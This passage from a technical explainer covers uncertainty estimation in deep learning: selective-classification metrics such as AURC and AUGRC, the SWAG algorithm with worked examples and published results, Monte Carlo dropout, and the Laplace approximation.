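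The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. If ties are broken at random, the example's AURC is about 0.109. Rejecting frames at random would give 0.18, because random rejection leaves the risk unchanged at every coverage (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026). A perfect ordering, with all 18 errors last, would give about 0.017.

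A few confident errors can dominate the AURC. At low coverage the model answers few inputs, so one error among them raises the risk sharply. Among 100 frames with distinct confidences, an error on the most confident frame adds about 0.052 to the AURC, while an error on the fiftieth most confident adds only 0.007. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and the four most confident ones caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. These confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

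Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. At 80% coverage the example's risk is then 8% rather than 10%. The area under this new curve, the AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC when every error counts equally:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. It correctly prefers the network with 8% errors to the one with 18%, at 0.048 against 0.058. When Traub and colleagues replaced the AURC with the AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets. That shows that the choice of score matters, but not that the AUGRC is always the right choice. Where a confident error could kill someone, an engineer may want to weight it heavily, provided that the labels are correct.

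### Calibration and ranking

Three other networks might give the same 100 answers with different confidences:

| Confidence on the 80 and the 20 frames | ECE | NLL | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.07 | 0.425 | 0.129 | 0.72 | 0.109 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.122 | 0.72 | 0.109 |
| 0.82 on every frame | 0 | 0.471 | 0.148 | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.581 | 0.195 | 0.72 | 0.109 |

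A network that always reports its average accuracy of 0.82 as its confidence gets a better ECE than the original network, although a constant confidence is useless for finding errors. NLL and the Brier score do not rank it above the original. They are proper scores, which are safer because a network cannot improve its expected score by leaving out information about individual frames.

The network with confidences of 0.60 and 0.55 is badly calibrated, but it would refer the same 20 frames to a human as the original network. Its NLL is still worse than the constant network's. Poorly scaled confidences can therefore worsen a network's proper score even when they rank the frames well, which is one reason to recalibrate methods before comparing them.

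Improving calibration can also damage the ranking. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) examines label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty. The method lowered the overall ECE but made right answers underconfident, so their confidences overlapped more with those of wrong answers. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many popular calibration methods hinder error detection more than they help. The conflict is avoidable, since the 2023 paper also reports improving calibration and ranking together.

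### Scores on small datasets

A method's score also depends on which examples are in its training set. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for scarce training data in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They compared six methods, including SWAG, deep ensembles (several independently trained networks) and dropout (one network run repeatedly with random units switched off). The networks predicted numbers, such as the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For each training size, the researchers drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each and tested it on the same held-out data.

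Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for numerical predictions:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. Lower is better. A statistical model of the 50 results then gave the posterior probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than ensembles:

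| Training examples | Concrete | Energy | Yacht | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.02 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.95 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Concrete data with 200 training examples, the probability was 0.450, so it was still unclear after 50 repetitions which method was better. The average scores were 0.423 for dropout and 0.422 for ensembles, with standard deviations across training sets of 0.043 and 0.063. If a team had only one such training set, one method would score better, but mostly by luck. On the Energy data, the evidence strongly favoured one method at 50 training examples and the other at 200.

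A single new experiment can miss a difference even when there is strong evidence for it on average. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that a new experiment would detect this only 72% of the time. Proper scores are also noisy. NLL varied more than CRPS at every training size, particularly for ordinary single networks, whose predicted variance sometimes shrank almost to zero.

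SWAG also sometimes failed to converge on small training sets. On the synthetic data, 58% of its runs converged with 30 examples, 88% with 50, and all with 200. Zhan and colleagues left the failed runs out of the scores, which makes SWAG look better than it was. Even so, its average CRPS with 30 examples was 1.40, compared with 0.22 for ensembles. With 500 examples the two were close, at 0.175 and 0.170.

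A hospital with 200 labelled scans of a rare disease may face the same difficulty. The evidence is indirect, because the study used small networks on tables of numbers, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether classification or larger networks behave the same way. But the hospital has little reason to trust a ranking from one small comparison, or to assume that a ranking from a large public benchmark will hold for its own data. It can retrain each method on several random subsets of its scans and compare the difference in scores between methods with the spread in scores across subsets. If the spread is larger, the amount of computation each method needs and how reliably it trains are better reasons to choose it than a slightly higher score.

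## How SWAG builds a distribution over networks from one training run

Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) samples weights from a Gaussian that it can fit during the second half of an ordinary training run, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is far too slow for everyday use. Maddox and colleagues based SWAG on the observation that if SGD's learning rate stays high, the weights keep moving around a region of networks that fit the training data. The spread of their path gives a rough idea of which other weights are plausible.

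### Stochastic Weight Averaging

SWAG extends Stochastic Weight Averaging (SWA), a method that returns one network instead of a distribution. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. Conventional training lowers the learning rate in stages until the weights almost stop moving. With SWA, the engineer typically breaks off after about three quarters of the usual training time and holds the learning rate at a fairly high constant value. The program then saves a snapshot of the weights after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training images. The final network uses the average of the $T$ snapshots:

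$$w_{\text{SWA}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i$$

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging the steps of a stochastic search to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. SWA adds a high learning rate, which keeps the snapshots far enough apart for their average to differ from each of them.

The 2018 paper gives a geometric explanation for why averaging the weights of several networks can produce a working network. Good weights form a wide, flat region, and SGD with a constant learning rate moves around its edge. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre, so SGD practically never visits the centre, but the average of many snapshots lands close to it. The loss on new images has a similar shape to the training loss but is slightly shifted. This shift may put weights at the edge on a steep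 slope of the test loss, while weights near the centre are far enough from the edge to stay in the flat region.

Izmailov and colleagues trained a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate throughout. The individual snapshots classified only about 65% of test images correctly. Averaging the snapshots from epoch 140 onwards raised accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 80.8% for conventional training. The recommended recipe starts from a partly trained network, and its gains over conventional training are smaller than this increase from averaging. With equal training time, SWA raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of VGG-16, an older 16-layer design, from 72.6% to 73.9%.

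SWA also comes close to averaging the snapshots' predictions. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to some class. For snapshots close to their average,

$$f(w_i)\approx f(w_{\text{SWA}})+\nabla f(w_{\text{SWA}})^\top(w_i-w_{\text{SWA}})$$

The deviations $w_i-w_{\text{SWA}}$ sum to zero, so the gradient terms cancel when the predictions are averaged, and the average differs from the SWA network's prediction only by smaller second-order terms. One SWA network can therefore approximate the average of many nearby networks with a fraction of the compute. But it gives only a point prediction and discards the disagreement between the snapshots.

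### The SWAG algorithm

Maddox and colleagues keep a record of that disagreement. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Start from trained weights $w_0$. Set the running mean $\bar w$ to $w_0$ and the running mean of squares $\overline{w^2}$ to $w_0^2$, squaring each weight separately.
2. Run SGD at a high constant learning rate and take a snapshot $w_i$ at regular intervals, usually once per epoch.
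3. Update both running averages. If $n$ sets of weights are already in the mean, the new mean is $(n\bar w+w_i)/(n+1)$, and the squares follow the same rule.
4. Store the deviation $D_i=w_i-\bar w$, and delete the oldest deviation once there are more than $K$.
5. At the end of the run, take the final mean as $w_{\text{SWA}}$ and compute a Gaussian from the averages and the stored deviations.
6. Draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw, and average the softmax outputs.

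The Gaussian's covariance has two parts. The diagonal part contains the variance of each weight on its own:

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\text{diag}\left(\overline{w^2}-\bar w^2\right)$$

A diagonal Gaussian does not capture how weights vary together. Suppose one weight always rises when another falls, so that the network's output barely changes. The Gaussian samples the two weights independently and produces combinations far from any that SGD visited.

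The other part supplies the missing correlations. Put the last $K$ deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix $\widehat D$. Then

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\widehat D\widehat D^\top$$

This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, but the program never has to write it out, because the $K$ columns contain all the information. "Low-rank" means the weights can move only along combinations of those $K$ columns.

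SWAG approximates the posterior with

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\left(w_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right)\right)$$

The factor of one half prevents the sum from counting each weight's variance twice, since both parts contain it. Maddox and colleagues also tried other scales with a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, and one half and one quarter gave the best negative log-likelihood (NLL).

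To draw a weight setting $\tilde w$, the program generates two lists of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries, and computes

$$\tilde w=w_{\text{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\widehat D z_2$$

The $z_1$ term shifts every weight separately. The $z_2$ term shifts all of them together, in directions that SGD took during the run.

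Networks with batch normalisation need one more step, because the averages and standard deviations they store during training don't fit newly drawn weights. The program must recompute them by passing training images through each sampled network. Skipping this step made the NLL clearly worse for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues needed only a random tenth of the training images for it.

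### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, and SGD visits (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 2.2), (0.8, 1.8) and (1.0, 2.0). The mean is (1, 2). The squares of the first weight average 1.02, so its variance is $1.02-1^2=0.02$. The variance of the second weight is $4.02-2^2=0.02$.

The deviations from the mean are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.2), (−0.2, −0.2) and (0, 0). For simplicity this example measures all of them from the final mean. The paper measures each from the running mean at the time, because the final mean isn't known until the run ends. With $K=4$, every entry of the low-rank matrix is $(0.2^2+0.2^2)/3\approx0.0267$, and the final covariance is

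$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0\\0&0.02\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.0267&0.0267\\0.0267&0.0267\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0.0233&0.0133\\0.0133&0.0233\end{pmatrix}$$

Each variance, 0.0233, is the average of two estimates of the same quantity. But only the low-rank part contributes to the covariance, so halving the sum cuts the covariance from 0.0267 to 0.0133. The two weights had a correlation of 1 during training. The fitted Gaussian keeps the direction of their joint movement but lowers the correlation to about 0.57.

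One draw might give $z_1=(0.5,-1)$ and $z_2=(0,1,-0.5,0)$. The separate shifts are then 0.05 for the first weight and −0.10 for the second, and the joint shift is about 0.12 for both. The sampled network has weights of roughly (1.17, 2.02), which SGD never visited.

Measuring deviations from the running mean instead would lower the low-rank entries to about 0.0167. The running means of the first weight are 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, so its deviations would be 0, 0.1, −0.2 and 0. The difference is large here because there are only four snapshots, whereas after a hundred the running mean hardly changes.

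### Memory and computing time

SWAG stores $K$ deviations and the two running averages, which together take as much memory as $K+2$ copies of the weights. Maddox and colleagues used $K=20$ in their image experiments. For a network of 25 million weights at four bytes each, that comes to 2.2 gigabytes, which can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. A full covariance matrix for the same network would have about $6\times10^{14}$ entries.

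SWAG adds little training time. On the CIFAR datasets, Maddox and colleagues trained every network for 300 epochs and took snapshots after epoch 160. On ImageNet, they downloaded trained networks, ran SGD for 10 more epochs and took four snapshots per epoch.

SWAG needs a lot of computation at prediction time, because 30 sampled networks require 30 forward passes per image. A car camera that delivers 30 frames per second would need 900 passes per second instead of 30. An engineer can draw the networks in advance and store them with their batch-normalisation statistics, but this doesn't reduce the number of passes. Fewer samples may be enough for some purposes. On a WideResNet, about three samples matched the NLL of the single SWA network, though accuracy became stable only at around 30. Maddox and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG where training time is short but predictions can wait, and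 they suggest medical scans as an example. Unlike a braking system, a scanner's software can spend a minute on an image.

### Why the path of SGD might resemble the posterior

A Gaussian fitted to SGD snapshots describes how SGD moves. The posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so connecting the two requires a further argument. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) give one in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, and it can be understood using a network with a single weight.

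Near its minimum $w^*$, suppose the average loss per training image is $\frac12 h(w-w^*)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. An SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ pulls the weight back towards $w^*$, shrinking its distance by a factor of $1-\eta h$. The step also adds noise, because a random batch of $B$ images gives only an estimate of the slope. If the slope for a single image has variance $c$, the noise added per step has variance $\eta^2c/B$. After many steps the pull and the noise balance, and the variance $v$ of the weight stays the same from one step to the next:

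$$v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\frac{\eta^2c}{B}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx\frac{\eta c}{2Bh}$$

The approximation holds for small $\eta$. For $N$ training images the posterior variance is $1/(Nh)$. Both variances are inversely proportional to $h$, so in a flat valley SGD wanders widely and the posterior is also wide. The two are equal when

$$\eta=\frac{2B}{Nc}$$

With 50,000 images, batches of 100 and $c=1$, this learning rate is 0.004.

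With many weights, $c$ becomes a covariance matrix $C$. Mandt and colleagues show that the constant learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior is then

$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{\text{tr}(C)}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\text{tr}(C)$ the total noise variance over all of them. An exact match needs noise of equal strength in every direction. If the noise is stronger in some directions, SGD spreads too far along them and too little along others. A separate learning rate for each direction could correct this, but working it out for a large network is impractical.

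The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant in the region SGD visits, the steps are small, and the loss is a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. In linear regression on a wine-quality dataset, the predicted spread closely matched the one Mandt and colleagues measured, but a deep network's loss is much less regular than that of linear regression.

### Where the assumptions fail

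Maddox and colleagues tested the theory on their own networks and say that it doesn't hold. The clearest failure is that the loss around the trained weights isn't shaped like a bowl. They computed the curvature of the training loss for PreResNet-164, a 164-layer ResNet variant, at the end of training on CIFAR-100. It was 3,580 in the most steeply upward direction but −272 in another, where the loss curves downwards. No Gaussian centred on these weights can match the posterior in that direction, because the posterior density increases as the weights move away.

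The predicted learning rates were also wrong. The formula gave values between about 1 and 4, at least ten times larger than the 0.1 or 0.01 that works in practice. Maddox and colleagues suspect that the noise acts in far fewer directions than there are weights, which would make $d$ the wrong number to use. The total noise variance did stay almost constant late in training, as the derivation requires, but this doesn't show that the variance was constant in each direction.

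Unless the learning rate is correct, the size of SWAG's uncertainty depends partly on the settings. According to the formula for $v$, halving $\eta$ halves the variance of the snapshots, although the data and therefore the posterior are the same. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate by its results on validation images. That is sensible, but it weakens one of their arguments for SWAG, that it doesn't need validation images as temperature scaling does. SWAG can run without them, but the user must then trust that a learning rate from someone else's experiment gives a suitable spread.

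Along the main directions of the SWAG covariance, the Gaussian fit the posterior well and was wide where the posterior was wide. A Gaussian with only the diagonal part had almost no variance in those directions, which is the best argument for storing the deviations. But twenty deviations cover a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions. All the SGD snapshots also come from one mode, so SWAG can't represent a very different network that fits the data equally well.

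These gaps may matter less than they seem to for ordinary photographs, since many directions in weight space hardly affect the predictions. They could matter a great deal for a moose in the road, because directions that don't affect predictions on the training images may still change the prediction there, and the training loss doesn't push SGD to explore them. The theory therefore makes SWAG plausible but doesn't show that its uncertainty is the right size, so the case for the method depends on how well it performs in tests.

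### The original experiments

The tests in the SWAG paper date from 2019. The method's inventors ran them, mostly on convolutional networks. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, they allow a direct comparison between SWAG and ensembles of independently trained networks:

| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per image | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conventional network | 1 | 1 | 0.9465 |
| SWA | 1 | 1 | 0.7370 |
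| SWA with temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.6770 |
| SWAG | 1 | 30 | 0.6595 |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | 0.6922 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 0.6478 |

SWAG had a better NLL than the ensemble of three and came close to the ensemble of five with a fifth of that ensemble's training. However, it needed six times as many forward passes as the ensemble of five, and it was less accurate than the ensemble of three (79.9% against 82.1%). An ensemble of three SWAG models, an approach later called MultiSWAG, did better still, with an NLL of 0.6178.

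Weight averaging (SWA) alone accounts for almost three quarters of SWAG's improvement over a conventional network, from 0.9465 to 0.6595. Adding temperature scaling to SWA closes much of the remaining gap, leaving SWAG ahead by 0.0175, which is less than the standard deviation of the temperature-scaled result over three runs (0.0191). The ensembles consisted of conventional networks without SWA or temperature scaling, so the comparison with them shows that SWAG performs well for its training time, but not how much the Gaussian contributes.

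Maddox and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the SGD snapshots themselves, without sampling weights from the Gaussian. On CIFAR-100, SWAG had a lower NLL than the snapshots with PreResNet-164 (0.660 against 0.784) and the WideResNet (0.608 against 0.766), but a higher NLL with VGG-16 (0.948 against 0.898). For the two larger networks, drawing new weights around the mean worked better than reusing the weights that SGD had visited.

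Calibration results were more mixed. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), with the lowest value for each network in bold. The Laplace approximation also puts a Gaussian around trained weights, but its spread comes from the curvature of the loss.

| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-161, ImageNet | ResNet-152, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
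| Conventional | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| SWA | 0.151 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| SWAG, diagonal part only | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| SWAG | 0.040 | 0.059 | **0.011** | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | **0.029** | 0.018 | 0.022 | **0.019** | **0.018** |
| Laplace | 0.078 | **0.016** | 0.038 | – | – |

SWAG improved on conventional training every time, but it had the lowest error for only one of the five networks. Temperature scaling, which adds one parameter and no extra forward passes, had the lowest error for three. The Laplace approximation had the lowest error for PreResNet-164, where SWAG's error was more than twice as large as with the diagonal part alone. Some of the gaps are small. For VGG-16, the difference between SWAG and temperature scaling is about as large as the variation between runs. SWAG had a slightly lower NLL on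 ImageNet, at 0.821 against 0.823 for ResNet-152. For images like those in the training set, an engineer with some spare labelled images has little reason to run thirty forward passes.

The case for SWAG is stronger when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes but different photographs. For WideResNet, the ECE was 0.156 with the conventional network, 0.137 with the SWA network after temperature scaling (using a temperature chosen on CIFAR-10), and 0.102 with SWAG. The methods ranked in the same order for VGG-16 and PreResNet-164.

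An ECE of 0.102 is still poor. The same SWAG model had an ECE of 0.009 on CIFAR-10, so its calibration error grew more than tenfold while its accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. A planner that treated its probabilities as accurate would be badly misled. Part of the error arises because STL-10 includes a monkey class that CIFAR-10 lacks, so the model can't classify those images correctly. The test therefore mixes distribution shift with an out-of-distribution class, and their effects can't be separated in the results.

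A further experiment looked at unseen classes alone. Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. As an uncertainty score they used the entropy of the predictive distribution,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. They then measured how far the entropies for familiar classes differed from those for unfamiliar ones, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms. Higher values mean better separation:

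| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Conventional network | 3.14 |
| Dropout | 3.04 |
| Conventional network with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG, diagonal part only | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

These results are weak evidence that SWAG would flag an unfamiliar object such as a moose. The paper's text names SWAG and dropout as the best methods on this measure, but in its table a single conventional network scores higher than dropout and not far below SWAG. SWA nearly halved the separation, and most of SWAG's improvement over SWA only made up for that loss. The table doesn't include variation between runs. The measure is also sensitive to the choice of histogram bins and the treatment of empty bins, and it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any threshold.

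### Changes to the recipe

Researchers have since altered several parts of the method. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, a study of medical images, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) took 30 snapshots over the last 30 epochs, but replaced SGD with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and had done better in their early tests. Maddox and colleagues had suggested trying such optimisers, but the learning-rate formula for plain SGD doesn't carry over to AdamW, so the case for this version depends even more on its test results.

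The covariance formula also varies between papers. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) replaces the one half with an adjustable factor. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which predicts forces between atoms, prints a formula that halves only the diagonal part. In the two-weight example, this would raise each variance from 0.0233 to 0.0367. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) print a formula that omits the division by $K-1$ in the low-rank part, which would give a variance of 0.05. Printed formulas and code often differ, so these may be slips. But anyone comparing two sets of SWAG results should check the code, because doubling the variance can change the calibration considerably.

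### Fine-tuned pretrained models

Most engineers now fine-tune a pretrained network on their own data, which suits SWAG because it also starts from trained weights. The 2019 ImageNet experiments already followed this pattern. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) fine-tunes a converged network, collects snapshots at even intervals, draws 30 samples and recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics on a tenth of the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) fits the Gaussian while fine-tuning a language model, without changing the model's design.

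*Uncertainty-aware neural emulation reveals climate-resilient maize traits at scale* (2026) gives a clear example of SWAG outside computer science, using a network that serves as a fast substitute for a crop simulation. After normal training, the study ran SGD for 40 epochs, saved one snapshot per epoch, and then drew 30 samples from the Gaussian. It used the spread of the 30 predictions to filter out unreliable ones.

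*SIFARI* (2026) uses SWAG to make a map of uncertainty for images that a network reconstructs from radio-telescope data. It continues training for 500 epochs at a constant learning rate, samples networks from the Gaussian and computes the standard deviation of the brightness at every pixel. To judge whether a feature in the image is real, it divides the brightness at that point by

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{SWAG}}^2+\sigma_{\text{th}}^2}$$

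where $\sigma_{\text{th}}$ is the thermal noise level. The second term matters in faint regions, where the sampled networks may agree closely. Without it, a tiny $\sigma_{\text{SWAG}}$ would make a faint smudge look like a certain detection. A camera system has the same need, because agreement between sampled weights doesn't account for noise in the sensor.

SWAG's storage requirements become a problem for large models. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 14 gigabytes, so $K+2=22$ copies would occupy 308 gigabytes. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) argue more broadly in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* that collecting snapshots or training repeatedly becomes impractical as models grow, leaving the largest ones without reliable uncertainty estimates. They propose adding randomness inside a trained model instead, and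 use SWAG as a baseline on weather and time-series forecasts.

Fitting the Gaussian to only a small set of added weights reduces the storage. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W^0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, so that $W=W^0+AB$. If $W^0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and $A$ has 8 columns, the correction has 16,000 weights instead of a million. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) fits SWAG to these added weights alone. Dubovik and colleagues go further. They compute $A$ and $B$ once from the pretrained weights, freeze them too, and learn only a small square matrix $R$ between them:

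$$W=W^0+ARB$$

In the example, $R$ has 64 weights. For RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, this cut the number of values stored for SWAG from 9.4 million to 74,000, with the adapter rank kept at 8 and the number of deviations at ten. Across four text-classification tasks, each version of SWAG had lower calibration error and NLL than the same fine-tuning without SWAG.

Detecting unfamiliar text was another matter. Dubovik and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and then tried to pick out texts from two other datasets by their entropy. This table gives the AUROC:

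| Fine-tuning method | News sentence pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LoRA with SWAG | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Small matrix $R$ | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Small matrix $R$ with SWAG | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Adding SWAG to ordinary LoRA pushed detection below chance, even though it raised the average entropy on the news sentences from 0.02 to 0.36. The model became less certain about unfamiliar text, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that it was usually at least as uncertain about familiar text. With the small matrix, SWAG helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other. These are language models, and a vision network might behave differently. Still, a team that adds SWAG to a fine-tuned perception model has to check uncertainty on familiar images too, because a rise on unfamiliar images alone doesn't prove that SWAG works.

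## Dropout, Laplace and variational approximations

SWAG estimates the spread of its Gaussian from the path of SGD late in training. Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of a trained network at random, the Laplace approximation measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and variational methods learn a spread for every weight during training. These methods need very different amounts of computation, and in some of them the spread depends little on the amount of training data.

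### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common remedy for overfitting. During training, it sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero for each image, so the network can't depend too heavily on any single unit. At test time, all units normally stay on, with the weights scaled down to compensate, and the network gives a point prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping dropout on at test time. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units off each time, and averages the outputs. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

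Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in 12 steps and ran each image through LeNet 100 times, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the softmax output could vary between passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass might have classified an image as a 5 with high confidence.

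"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" uses 1,000 stochastic forward passes for some of its plots but reports that 10 give a reasonable estimate of the predictive mean and uncertainty. The passes can run in parallel, which reduces latency but not total computation.

The Bayesian interpretation starts from the fact that switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a column of the next layer's weight matrix to zero. Each pass therefore uses a random matrix

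$$W=M\,\text{diag}(z),\qquad P(z_j=0)=r,\quad P(z_j=1)=1-r$$

where $M$ contains the trained weights and $r$ is the dropout rate. This defines a distribution $q(w)$ over weights. Variational inference picks, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the posterior. It does this by minimising

$$F(q)=-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\right]+\text{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

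The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first term of $F$ falls as the fit to the data improves, and the second rises with distance from the prior. Dropout training estimates the first term with one random draw per image, and Gal and Ghahramani show that the second term approximately reduces to weight decay. So ordinary dropout training minimises something close to $F$, although the posterior in their proof belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that the network approximates.

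### Does dropout's spread shrink with more data?

If a unit adds 2 to the pedestrian score when it is on and nothing when it is off, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives its contribution a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.6$. This standard deviation is the same whether the network learned the value 2 from a hundred images or a million, whereas a posterior would narrow as the data grew.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a lemma to show that dropout does not account for the amount of evidence. If an engineer duplicates every training example, the average loss stays the same, so dropout training has the same solution and the outputs have the same spread. Under Bayes' rule, each example would count twice and the posterior would be narrower. The paper admits that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since exact copies add no information.

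Gal and Ghahramani found some evidence that the dropout rate matters less than it seems to. They trained networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The spreads of their predictions differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end, because training also adjusts the weights. The experiment used one small dataset and didn't test how the amount of data affects the spread.

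*Concrete Dropout* (2017) offers a better answer by learning the dropout rates. A unit that is either on or off provides no gradient for its rate, so during training the method replaces the switch with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The KL term pulls the rates towards one half, where the switching is most random, while the data term usually pulls them down. The data term's pull gets stronger with more data, so the rates fall. This meets the objection, but not for an engineer who reuses a network with a hand-picked rate.

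### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from a finished network, but it derives the spread from the loss. Since the training loss $L(w)$ is the negative log posterior up to a constant, a bowl-shaped loss near the trained weights $\hat w$ makes the posterior there approximately Gaussian:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\left(\hat w,\,H^{-1}\right),\qquad H=\nabla^2L(\hat w)$$

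The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the variance is small.

Take a classifier with a single weight. It gives an image a probability $\sigma(wx)$ of showing a pedestrian, where $x$ is the strength of some visual feature and $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Ten training images all have $x=1$, and eight of them show a pedestrian. With a prior variance of 4, the loss is

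$$L(w)=-8\ln\sigma(w)-2\ln\left(1-\sigma(w)\right)+\frac{w^2}{8}$$

It is lowest at $\hat w=1.21$, where $\sigma(\hat w)=0.77$. The second derivative there is $10\times0.77\times0.23+0.25\approx2.02$, so the Laplace variance is $v=1/2.02\approx0.49$.

To make a prediction, the program must average $\sigma(wx)$ over this Gaussian. No exact formula exists, but a standard approximation, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, also use, is

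$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\sigma\left(\frac{\hat wx}{\sqrt{1+\pi vx^2/8}}\right)$$

The last column of this table repeats the calculation with 40 images, 32 of them showing pedestrians, which gives $\hat w=1.34$ and $v=0.15$:

| Feature strength $x$ | Trained weight alone, 10 images | Laplace, 10 images | Laplace, 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.94 | 0.994 |
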